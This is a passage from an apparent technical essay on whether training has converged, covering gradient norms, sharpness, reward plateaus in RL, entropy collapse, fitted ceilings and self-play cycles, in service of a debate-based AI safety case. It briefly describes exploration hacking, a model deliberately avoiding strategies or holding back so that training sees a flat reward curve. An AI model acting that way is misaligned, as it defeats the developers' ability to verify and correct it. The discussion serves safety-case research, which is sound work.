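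g/W = √(2c/η)

If the schedule cuts η to a hundredth of its earlier value, the ratio at which they balance becomes ten times as large. The actual ratio rises more slowly, because small steps take a long time to change the weights. In a 120-million-parameter language model trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled near the end. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect.

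Defazio's correction reduces the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the balancing ratio constant. This removed most of the rise in the language model and lowered its loss. On ImageNet, it removed the jump at the end of training but left a slow upward drift that the theory doesn't explain.

Optimiser studies suggest that late rises are common:

- *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that gradient norms rose while the learning rate decayed, for every optimiser in its comparison, without any increase in loss.
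- Its 2026 sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), traced the rise in the attention layers of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Weight norms shrank as the learning rate decayed, and gradient norms grew as the theory predicts.
- Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found similar gradient-norm curves for most of their optimisers. The exceptions were Signum and Lion, which base each update on the signs of the gradients and showed a bump instead.
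- In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully documented run of a one-billion-parameter model, some attention weights stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. From then on, weight decay and the learning rate essentially determined the relative size of their updates.

A weight norm can thus stop growing because two forces in the optimiser balance, even while the model is still learning. A rising gradient norm is just as ambiguous. *ScheduleFree+* explains that it means the effective learning rate of a normalised layer is rising, because a step of a given size turns a shorter weight vector through a larger angle. The plotted learning rate then understates how quickly the layer is changing.

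Multiplying the gradient norm by the weight norm would remove the effect of scale for a normalised layer. Without this correction, a change in weight decay could look like a change in how close the model is to an optimum. Anyone who uses gradient norms as evidence of convergence should make the correction and estimate the gradient from a large sample.

### Networks with no optimum to reach

Weight decay can leave a network with no meaningful stationary point. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) prove this in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* for networks whose outputs stay the same when some group of the weights is rescaled, if training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

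The gradient of the ordinary loss is at right angles to that group of weights, because scaling them all by the same positive factor doesn't change the outputs. The gradient of the penalty points along them. Gradients at right angles can't cancel unless both are zero, so the total gradient can be zero only if every weight in the group is zero. Many networks with normalisation layers have such a group. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero, which can create stationary points, but only where the signals are almost as small as that constant and the loss surface is extremely sharp.

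No useful checkpoint of such a network is a local optimum of the penalised loss, because shrinking the weights slightly would always lower the penalty without changing any output. That improvement is irrelevant to safety, since the equilibrium in the debate sketch can be an equilibrium over policies, and two sets of weights that give the same outputs are the same policy. A sensible test would therefore leave out the penalty and ignore changes of scale.

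### The edge of stability

The largest curvature, known as the sharpness, is easier to measure than the most negative curvature, but it mostly reflects the learning rate. In the one-weight bowl without noise, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − ηλ, so if the curvature λ is above 2/η, the model overshoots by more each time. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the threshold is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so the distance shrinks, and 210 gives −1.1, so it grows.

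Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the gradient from all the training data at each step. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached this threshold, 2/η, and then hover at or just above it. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long ones.

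When the researchers cut the learning rate, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started to rise again. This helps explain why smaller learning rates didn't bring the ImageNet model closer to a stationary point. Lowering the rate lets the model move into sharper regions, where the same small movement of the weights produces a larger gradient.

Ahn and colleagues prove that if every stationary point in a region either has a direction of downward curvature or is sharper than 2/η, then, under mild technical conditions, gradient descent will not converge to any of them from almost every starting point. Training can therefore fail to reach a local optimum, however long it runs, because the step size is too large for it to settle there.

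Cohen and colleagues saw the loss keep falling long after the sharpness had levelled off, so stable sharpness is not evidence of convergence. Sharpness also doesn't help with the textbook test, because it describes only the steepest upward direction, and the loss may still fall in another. Tran and colleagues offer a substitute that takes little compute, which divides the change in gradient between two successive steps by the distance moved. It tracked the sharpness closely on small networks, but it has the same limitation.

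Most of this evidence comes from full-batch training on small image sets. Cohen and colleagues report that the sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value with ordinary SGD, though the learning rate and batch size still influence it. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, shows that the pattern doesn't hold for all convex, differentiable networks, and objects to applying theorems about smooth functions to networks whose loss surfaces have kinks.

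The gradient can stay large near a minimum if the minimum is at a kink. The function |x| has its minimum at zero, where the gradient is undefined, and everywhere else the gradient is 1 or −1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 could jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, with a gradient norm of 1 even though the function is within 0.05 of its minimum. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, often have local optima at such kinks. Kumar notes that most recent language and image models use a smooth alternative, so the problem is probably less serious for them.

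### False stationary points

Since ordinary training rarely ends at a stationary point, researchers have looked for one with other algorithms, such as Newton-type methods. These use the Hessian to estimate where the gradient will reach zero, move there and repeat. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that these searches often stop where the gradient is not zero.

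The problem arises where the loss is almost a straight slope in the direction of the gradient. The gradient isn't zero, but moving along it barely changes it, so the algorithm has no information about where the gradient would reach zero. Frye and colleagues call these places gradient-flat. One of their examples includes the terms x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x, whose slope along x is x³ − 6x + 9. This slope is zero only at x = −3, but it has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2. A search that starts near x = √2 can stop there, whereas ordinary gradient descent would continue downhill.

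The researchers ran 100 searches on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits. After 500 iterations, 14% had found likely stationary points, 28% were in gradient-flat regions, and the rest had reached neither. One search in a gradient-flat region had a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, lower than any value seen during ordinary training of the same network. That was still about 200,000 times the researchers' cutoff for a stationary point, but it would have met a looser cutoff.

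This casts doubt on some earlier evidence that neural networks have no bad local optima, because the points those studies examined may not have been stationary. The networks tested here were tiny, but Frye and colleagues expect larger ones to have more gradient-flat regions, since their Hessians have more zero eigenvalues.

Evidence of convergence should include both a small gradient norm G and the curvature λ along the gradient, which takes one multiplication of the Hessian by the gradient to compute. If λ is close to zero and the gradient isn't, these local measurements don't show how far the loss will keep falling in that direction. The quadratic estimate of the remaining decrease, G²/(2λ), can be large even when G is small.

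### Tests that compare successive gradients

A test named after the statistician Georg Pflug detects convergence without estimating the gradient norm. It takes the dot product of each batch gradient with the next and keeps a running total. While training is steadily reducing the loss, successive gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the products are positive on average. Once the model is oscillating around an optimum, each step tends to undo the last, and the average becomes negative. The test signals convergence when the running total falls below zero.

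In the one-weight bowl, the average product at the noise floor is −ηλs²/(2 − ηλ). With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and λ = s² = 1, this is −0.053, while single products have a standard deviation of about 1.05. The measured average therefore takes about 1,600 steps to be two standard errors below zero. With η = 0.01, it takes about 160,000 steps.

Bouncing between the valley's walls is a bigger problem for the test than noise. In the valley example, where the loss also falls by 0.001 for each unit of y, the slope along the valley adds only 0.000001 to the average product. The bouncing has an effect more than 50,000 times as large, so the test would indicate convergence while the model was still moving downhill.

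Tran and colleagues' experiments suggest that this happens in real training. They multiplied each update by the gradient that followed it. In plain SGD, this is Pflug's product with the sign reversed and scaled by the learning rate, although their optimisers also used momentum or other adjustments. The result was positive on average in nearly every deep-learning experiment, even though the models were still making progress. The exception was GPT-2 on one data set, where the result became positive when they shuffled the data. Pflug's test is therefore worse at detecting an optimum than at detecting that noise has become important, which is a good reason to lower the learning rate.

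### Perturbing the weights

A perturbation test moves the weights slightly and checks whether the loss falls. Buhl and colleagues suggest something similar for debate. A model can pass a perturbation test without being at a local optimum, because there are so many directions to check. Suppose a model at a stationary point has a million weights, and the loss has a curvature of 10 in a thousand directions, −1 in one and 0 in the rest. A random nudge will almost certainly raise the loss, because the thousand steep directions outweigh the single downward one, so the model would pass the test at a saddle point.

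The local learning coefficient is a more refined measure of the loss around a minimum. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings are equivalent. Near a local minimum, the volume of weight space where the loss is less than ε above the minimum shrinks roughly as a power of ε as ε shrinks, and the coefficient is the exponent. It is 1 for a loss of x² + y², 3/4 for x² + y⁴, and 1/2 for x² alone, where y has no effect. A lower coefficient means a broader, more degenerate minimum, and the coefficient can reflect differences that the Hessian can't detect.

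Researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander randomly near the checkpoint, with a weak pull towards it, and calculating:

estimate = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β, which controls how far the weights move during sampling, is usually 1/ln n. The theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum, where the coefficient can't be negative. A clearly negative estimate therefore means that the sampler found nearby weights with lower loss, which is evidence that the checkpoint isn't at a local minimum.

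A positive estimate is much weaker evidence for one. With a million training examples, nβ is about 72,000. If the sampler found a direction that lowered the loss by 0.001, the estimate would fall by about 72. But each ordinary bowl-shaped direction adds one half, so a thousand of them would add 500 and the estimate would still be positive.

AISI lists the local learning coefficient among the quantities that might distinguish phases of training, and asks whether it can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. AISI separately asks whether learning theory can detect a local minimum. An earlier proof by Ahn and colleagues partly answers this question, because it implies that many networks with weight decay have no useful minimum of the full training loss. For other networks, the available measurements are better at ruling out a local minimum than at confirming one.

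AISI also asks for a critical learning rate that would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy, a question on which it knew of no earlier work. A theorem giving such a rate would be more useful than a better detector of convergence, because it would show which equilibrium the models reach as well as whether they reach one.

### Whether near-optimal reward is enough

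A defender of the debate sketch could reply that the argument doesn't need a strict local optimum. The error bound by Brown-Cohen and colleagues depends on α, the most a player could still gain by changing its policy, and not on gradients. A model that keeps moving around an optimum could satisfy the bound while failing the textbook test at every step.

This reply is right about the theorem, and it is a good reason to stop asking whether the gradient is exactly zero. But a local optimum wouldn't be enough for the theorem either, so developers need to estimate the remaining gain.

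Local measurements can limit that gain only for policies near the current weights. Within a distance r of those weights, a player can gain at most Gr + mr²/2, where G here is the norm of the gradient of its payoff and m is the greatest curvature in its favour within that distance. In the worked debate example, α had to be below about 0.00016, so even with m = 0 and r = 1, G would have to be below that too. If gradients from single debates varied as widely as in the earlier example, with σ = 10, sampling noise alone would push the estimate of G above this limit unless the sample included at least about four billion debates. Taking the dot product of gradient estimates from two independent samples avoids this upward bias and should require fewer debates.

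Developers who drop the requirement for a local optimum therefore still face the harder part of the argument. They need an upper limit on the reward any feasible policy could earn, or a search thorough enough that failing to find a better policy is evidence that none exists. Exploration hacking would undermine such a search if it relied on the same training process, because a model that avoids a strategy produces no gradient towards it.

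## Reward plateaus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from what it tries, whereas in supervised training every example includes a correct answer, even one the model would never have produced itself. If a model trained by reinforcement learning rarely tries a better strategy, its reward can stop rising far below what it could earn.

### How a better strategy can go unlearned

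Suppose a model has two ways of solving a type of problem. Its usual method earns an average reward of 0.6, and a rarer method always earns 1. A single weight z sets the probability p of choosing the rarer method, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p, and its gradient is:

gradient = 0.4 × p(1 − p)

When p is tiny, so is the gradient, because the model has to use the rare method to learn that the method earns reward. A given change in z also changes p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), so p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same squared dependence for a simplified language model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out.

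With a learning rate of 0.1 and p starting at 0.001, p takes about 22,600 steps to reach 0.01, while the average reward rises only from 0.6004 to 0.604. In the next 5,400 steps, p reaches 0.99 and the reward rises to 0.996. If p had started at 0.0001, it would have taken about 248,000 steps to reach 0.01. Initial rarity therefore matters much more here than initial distance does near an ordinary saddle point, where starting ten times closer adds only a fixed number of steps.

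### Groups of answers that give no gradient

That calculation used the exact average reward, but real training estimates it from samples. A widely used algorithm for problems with checkable answers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model generates a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

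advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

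With a success rate p and G answers per group, the probability that a group gives no gradient is (1 − p)^G + p^G. For groups of 16:

| Success rate | Groups with no gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

At a success rate of 1%, the model would need to generate 69 answers per problem for half the groups to include a correct one.

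Suppose a model solves 60% of its training problems 99.9% of the time and the other 40% only 0.1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6, and 98% of its groups give no gradient. The reward curve would look flat and the measured gradient would be very small, just as they would near an optimum. But the average reward could still rise by up to 0.4 if the model learned to solve the harder problems reliably.

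Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that leaving these groups out of the training batch improved long-run performance, as did permanently dropping any problem that the model already solved in at least 90% of attempts. These changes concentrate training on problems the model can still learn from, but they can't produce a gradient for a problem that the model always fails.

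A run can also fall into a state where nearly every group fails. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600. Within 400 more steps its accuracy fell to 0.2%, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the failure, most updates had no reward differences to learn from. The plateau that followed was far from an optimum, since the same model had scored much higher a few hundred steps earlier.

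### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, which for a single token is:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and researchers usually report the average over many positions. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.056.

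*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the fall in entropy as a feedback loop. Training makes successful answers more likely, which concentrates probability on fewer answers. The model then explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower range of answers. If the loop continues until little variety is left, the result is entropy collapse.

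Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in runs that did nothing to preserve it, and that performance levelled off as it did. They fitted this relation between entropy H and performance R:

R = −a e^H + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. R is highest when the entropy reaches zero, where it equals b − a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, for example, performance is 0.25 at an entropy of 1.5, 0.54 at 0.5 and 0.59 at 0.1. It cannot exceed 0.6, even if a model that kept exploring could score much higher.

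Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and measured how the variety of its whole solutions changed. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

In another of their experiments, training appears to have removed a good solution. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs of up to 100,000 numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After training on mathematics and programming, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow. The same training raised its average accuracy on the benchmark from 19.7% to 31.6%. This problem came from a test set, but if the model began to fail every attempt at a training problem, that problem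 would stop providing any gradient.

### Breaking a plateau by restoring exploration

If lost variety causes a plateau, preserving variety should raise it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured the model's entropy on 1,000 problems before training, then rewarded variety whenever entropy fell below that level, with a bonus that grew until entropy recovered. Without the bonus, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam, rose sharply but soon levelled off, and it stayed below the accuracy of the run with the bonus. The early plateau therefore wasn't the limit of what the model could learn from the same problems.

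Another approach is to change how far a batch of answers can move each token's probability. GRPO usually stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, so a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2% before the model generates new answers. Jin and colleagues found that raising this limit to 28% prevented entropy collapse.

Cui and colleagues restrained updates to the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, using two methods called Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives their results for a 32-billion-parameter model:

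| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 35.6% | 22.3% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov improved AIME scores by about 15 points, but the overall average by only 6.4. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 2.0 points. The larger gains on the hardest tests make sense if exploration matters most where success is rare.

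The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found that runs whose entropy collapsed early generally did worse on tests. It compared two entropy bonuses, and the one five times as strong preserved more variety and gave better test results.

Longer training can help too. The best-known example is ProRL. Khatri and colleagues report that this earlier project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The model found solutions it had not produced before and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. But the recipe also included entropy controls and periodic resets of the policy, so the gains can't be attributed to longer training alone.

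The evidence doesn't support using low entropy as a sign that a plateau is premature. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy during training, which ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 for five mathematics benchmarks. For a programming benchmark the correlation was −0.89, meaning that accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was lower. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500. Khatri and colleagues compared two batch sizes and found nearly identical entropy curves, although the larger batches gave much better results.

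A well-trained model should also have low entropy on problems with one good answer. A better test is to restore some variety and continue training. If the reward then rises, the plateau was premature. If it doesn't, there may still be a better strategy that the added variety didn't include.

### Fitting a ceiling to the reward

Developers can also fit a curve to the reward and estimate where it will level off, much as they do for the asymptote of a loss curve. Khatri and colleagues carried out the largest published study of this kind, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held out 1,000 problems, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each one 16 times and recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate. They fitted this formula to the results:

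R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R_0 is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of C.

For their longest run, the researchers fitted the formula to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the predicted curve. The fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. By this fit, the model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. A similar forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, was also accurate.

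This is much better evidence than a flat curve alone, because the forecast could have failed. It gives good reason to think that training for a while longer with the same settings would not have improved the run greatly. But the researchers estimated from three repeated runs that the ceiling has an error margin of about 0.02. That is precise enough to compare training recipes, but far too coarse to show that the remaining gain is as small as the debate theorem requires.

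The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. When the researchers fitted a power law to the same stretch of the run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid still gave 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to later results, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. They had good reason to prefer the sigmoid, but they could confirm the choice only by continuing the run.

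The fitting procedure considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. Such limits can determine the result of a fit, as with loss curves, but they probably didn't here, because the estimate of 0.645 is well inside the range.

### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

A fitted ceiling applies to a model trained in a particular way. Khatri and colleagues found that several changes to the training recipe or the model raised it:

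| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The change in arithmetic is the most striking because it left the problems and the size of the model unchanged. In large-scale reinforcement learning, one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. They use different numerical methods, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities to decide how strongly to reinforce each token, so small discrepancies distort the updates. Calculating the final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61,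 so the earlier plateau was due to the training recipe rather than the difficulty of the task.

For one common algorithm, reward also plateaued at a lower level when the limit on increases in token probability was set too low or too high. The setting made little difference for other algorithms.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings now differed by no more than the error margin. Going back to the less precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it made the larger one perform worse. Longer answers and larger batches each raised the smaller model's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, so agreement among similar recipes doesn't rule out a very different one doing better.

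These improvements can also be hard to see at first. With longer answers, the model needed about 11,300 GPU-hours to reach half its total gain, compared with about 2,500 under the original settings. A short comparison would therefore have made the longer-answer recipe look worse, even though it had the higher ceiling.

### When the data can't determine the ceiling

Estimating the ceiling reliably can take a lot of computing. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. Their main experiments covered models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Only the 20-million-parameter models came close enough to a plateau for the researchers to fit a ceiling. The researchers estimate that larger models would need about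 ten times as much reinforcement learning per run.

Even among the ten runs with the smallest models, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. A reward plateau can therefore reflect what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. In that case, more pretraining might raise the plateau when more reinforcement learning would not.

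For the larger models, Shen and colleagues used a simpler formula in which the reward rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing. This log-linear formula has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail because the pass rate can't exceed 1, but it can fit the middle of a sigmoid very well.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, both the sigmoid and the log-linear formula closely approximate the reward over a limited range of training. The error shrinks with the square of the range's width, measured by how much the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes. The result does not apply outside that range, and they point out that the fitted ceiling need not equal the reward that training eventually approaches.

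They also fitted the two formulas to the first 200 steps of real training runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly as the log-linear formula predicted. The model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. The early fits had been almost indistinguishable, so they couldn't have shown which run was closer to its limit.

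For one benchmark, the fitted ceiling even depended on whether Cheng and colleagues measured computing in training steps or GPU-hours. The model trained on both subjects scored 36.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after 200 steps. The sigmoid fitted to training steps had a ceiling of 38.0%, which suggests that the model had almost finished improving. The ceiling was 48.5% when they used GPU-hours, which leaves room for about 12 more points. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on the same benchmark was 100%, the highest value allowed, and the curve's halfway point was far beyond the range of the data.

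A developer should therefore compare several fits, as with loss curves, but vary the unit of computing as well as the formula. Even if the fitted ceilings agree, they apply only to strategies the model has already begun to learn.

### Late jumps in reward

A fitted curve can't predict a jump that depends on a strategy the model has barely tried. In the example with two methods, the average reward is 0.602 at step 20,000 but passes 0.99 before step 27,000. Ordinary noise would hide the small early rise, and a sigmoid fitted to the first 20,000 steps could easily put the ceiling near 0.6.

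Shen and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues, who found sudden improvements of this kind on some problems and complete failure on others. Shen and colleagues' own chess experiments show how such a change can start. On some hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's three most likely moves. On others, it strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which would make the correct move even harder to discover.

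As with loss, big jumps in the average are probably less likely when training covers many kinds of problem, although a new strategy that works on most of them could still cause one. The risk of a jump seems greatest when many problems have success rates close to zero. Developers can check for this by reporting success rates for individual problems as well as the average.

### Exploration guarantees

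The debate safety case sketch relies on exploration guarantees, which Buhl and colleagues define as evidence that the models are "not foregoing high reward from unexplored strategies". A quantitative guarantee would limit how much more reward a model could earn with any strategy within its abilities. A small enough limit would supply the bound on remaining gains that the debate theorem requires. A reward curve can't provide such a guarantee, because a model that held back during training could produce the same flat curve as one that had nothing left to learn.

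Buhl and colleagues suggest having a trusted model make many attempts at each problem and keeping the best. This would give a lower bound on how well the model in training should be able to explore. For example, if a trusted model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the best of 256 attempts will succeed 92% of the time. A stronger model that has levelled off well below that on the same problems has probably missed something.

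Cheng and colleagues report that the original Qwen model solved 63% of a benchmark's 377 programming problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, the model's accuracy on a single attempt was 31.6%. Random sampling from the original model could therefore find many correct programs that the trained model didn't reliably produce. This doesn't prove that some training method could make the model find them on its first attempt, but it is a reason not to treat 31.6% as a limit.

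Sampling is less useful for showing that no better strategy exists. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.29%, with 95% confidence. Even a true rate of zero wouldn't show that the model couldn't learn to solve the problem with further training. Cheng and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes, and it failed all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it succeeded in 749.

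Buhl and colleagues suggest several other approaches:

- training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring
- using the structure of the weights to look for additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward
- analysing the model's internal workings to judge whether the plateau came from reaching equilibrium or from a failure to explore
- testing on other models whether particular training techniques reliably force exploration

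They expect that new methods for examining a model's internals will be needed. Until robust guarantees exist, a developer can show that attempts to break a reward plateau failed, but not that the model cannot reach a better strategy.

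## Flat curves when two models train against each other

With fixed problems and a fixed checker, a reward of 0.6 reflects the same level of skill at step 100 and at step 10,000. When two models train against each other, the same reward can reflect different levels of skill, because each model's reward depends on how good the other has become. A flat curve can come from two models that have stopped learning or from two that are improving at the same speed.

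### Why win rates stay level

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself. Two equal copies each win half their games whether they play badly or well, so a win rate that stays at 50% is almost no evidence of convergence. Under the Elo rating formula, a player rated d points above its opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its games, which is 64% for a 100-point lead. This fraction depends only on the difference in ratings, so it stays the same if both players gain 500 points.

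When the two models have different roles, a model's reward can even fall while the model improves. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains a proposer that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them. The solver's reward dipped during training, which the researchers attribute to the proposer setting harder tasks. When the proposer was fixed, the solver's reward was higher and quickly levelled off near 0.9, but that solver scored substantially lower on average in the final evaluation.

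Playing new checkpoints against a fixed set of old ones makes progress visible again. *ShuttleArena* (2026) does this in a badminton simulation, with 200 rallies per pairing. Near a 50% win rate, the sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way, which is roughly how much a 50-point Elo lead would shift the win rate. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 9,600 rallies per pairing.

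Old checkpoints are still a narrow range of opponents. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, used several recipes to train agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens. The agents from one recipe, which included games against fixed outside opponents, were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat, but on average they finished 17.7th of 20 in a playoff against the other trained agents. A good record against the training population is therefore weak evidence of strength against other opponents.

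A single rating also implies that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But in 15% of the trios drawn from Ananda Kumar's top 20 agents, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If coin tosses had decided each pairing, the figure would be 25%. Training can cycle in this way indefinitely, with each new model beating the last.

### A game that never settles

A simple game shows how this happens. One player chooses x to lower f(x, y) = xy, and the other chooses y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because at any other point at least one player could gain by moving.

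Suppose both players take gradient steps at the same time, with a learning rate of 0.1:

x_new = x − 0.1y

y_new = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding these gives x_new² + y_new² = 1.01(x² + y²). The players spiral outwards, completing a turn every 63 steps. Their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles in about 139 steps. A smaller learning rate η slows the spiral but can't reverse it, because the factor 1 + η² is always above 1.

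The players might instead take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x. This is common when training neural networks because the software doesn't have to store the previous weights. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that players who take turns keep circling the equilibrium. In this example, x² + y² − 0.1xy never changes, so if the players start at x = 1 and y = 0, their distance from equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03 however long they train.

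The average payoff gives no sign of this. Each update to x changes x² by −0.1y(x + x_new), which is −0.1 times the sum of the payoffs just before and just after the update. When we add up these changes over T steps, the intermediate values of x² cancel:

sum of payoffs = (x_0² − x_T²) / 0.1

Here x_0 and x_T are the first and last values of x. Starting from x = 1, the sum never exceeds 10, so the average over 1,000 steps, with two payoffs per step, is at most 0.005. The raw payoff keeps swinging between about −0.48 and 0.53, but a curve smoothed over a few hundred steps would be nearly flat at zero, the equilibrium payoff, even though the players are no closer to equilibrium than when they started.

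Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove a similar result for a broad family of learning rules. The result covers zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) with an equilibrium in which both players randomize over all their available actions. With very small steps, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The players' average strategies over time converge to equilibrium, but a deployed checkpoint could come from any point on the cycle. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the cycling result to a large class of games with more complicated landscapes.

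Other update rules avoid the problem in simple games. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, calculates the gradient there, then uses that gradient to step from the original position. With the same learning rate, this halves the distance from equilibrium in the xy game about every 139 steps. None of these proofs covers large language models, whose training may or may not cycle, but they show that an average payoff can stay constant without the players approaching an equilibrium.

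### Exploitability

A better test is to ask how badly a policy does against an opponent that has learned to beat it. Let v(π, σ) be the average payoff of policy π against opponent σ, and let v* be the payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. Then:

exploitability(π) = v* − (the lowest value of v(π, σ) for any σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. A player that always chooses rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Yet two copies of this player would draw every game, so each would receive the equilibrium payoff of 0.

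For a pair of players in a zero-sum game, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, take the average of the two exploitabilities. The equilibrium payoffs cancel, so nobody needs to know them:

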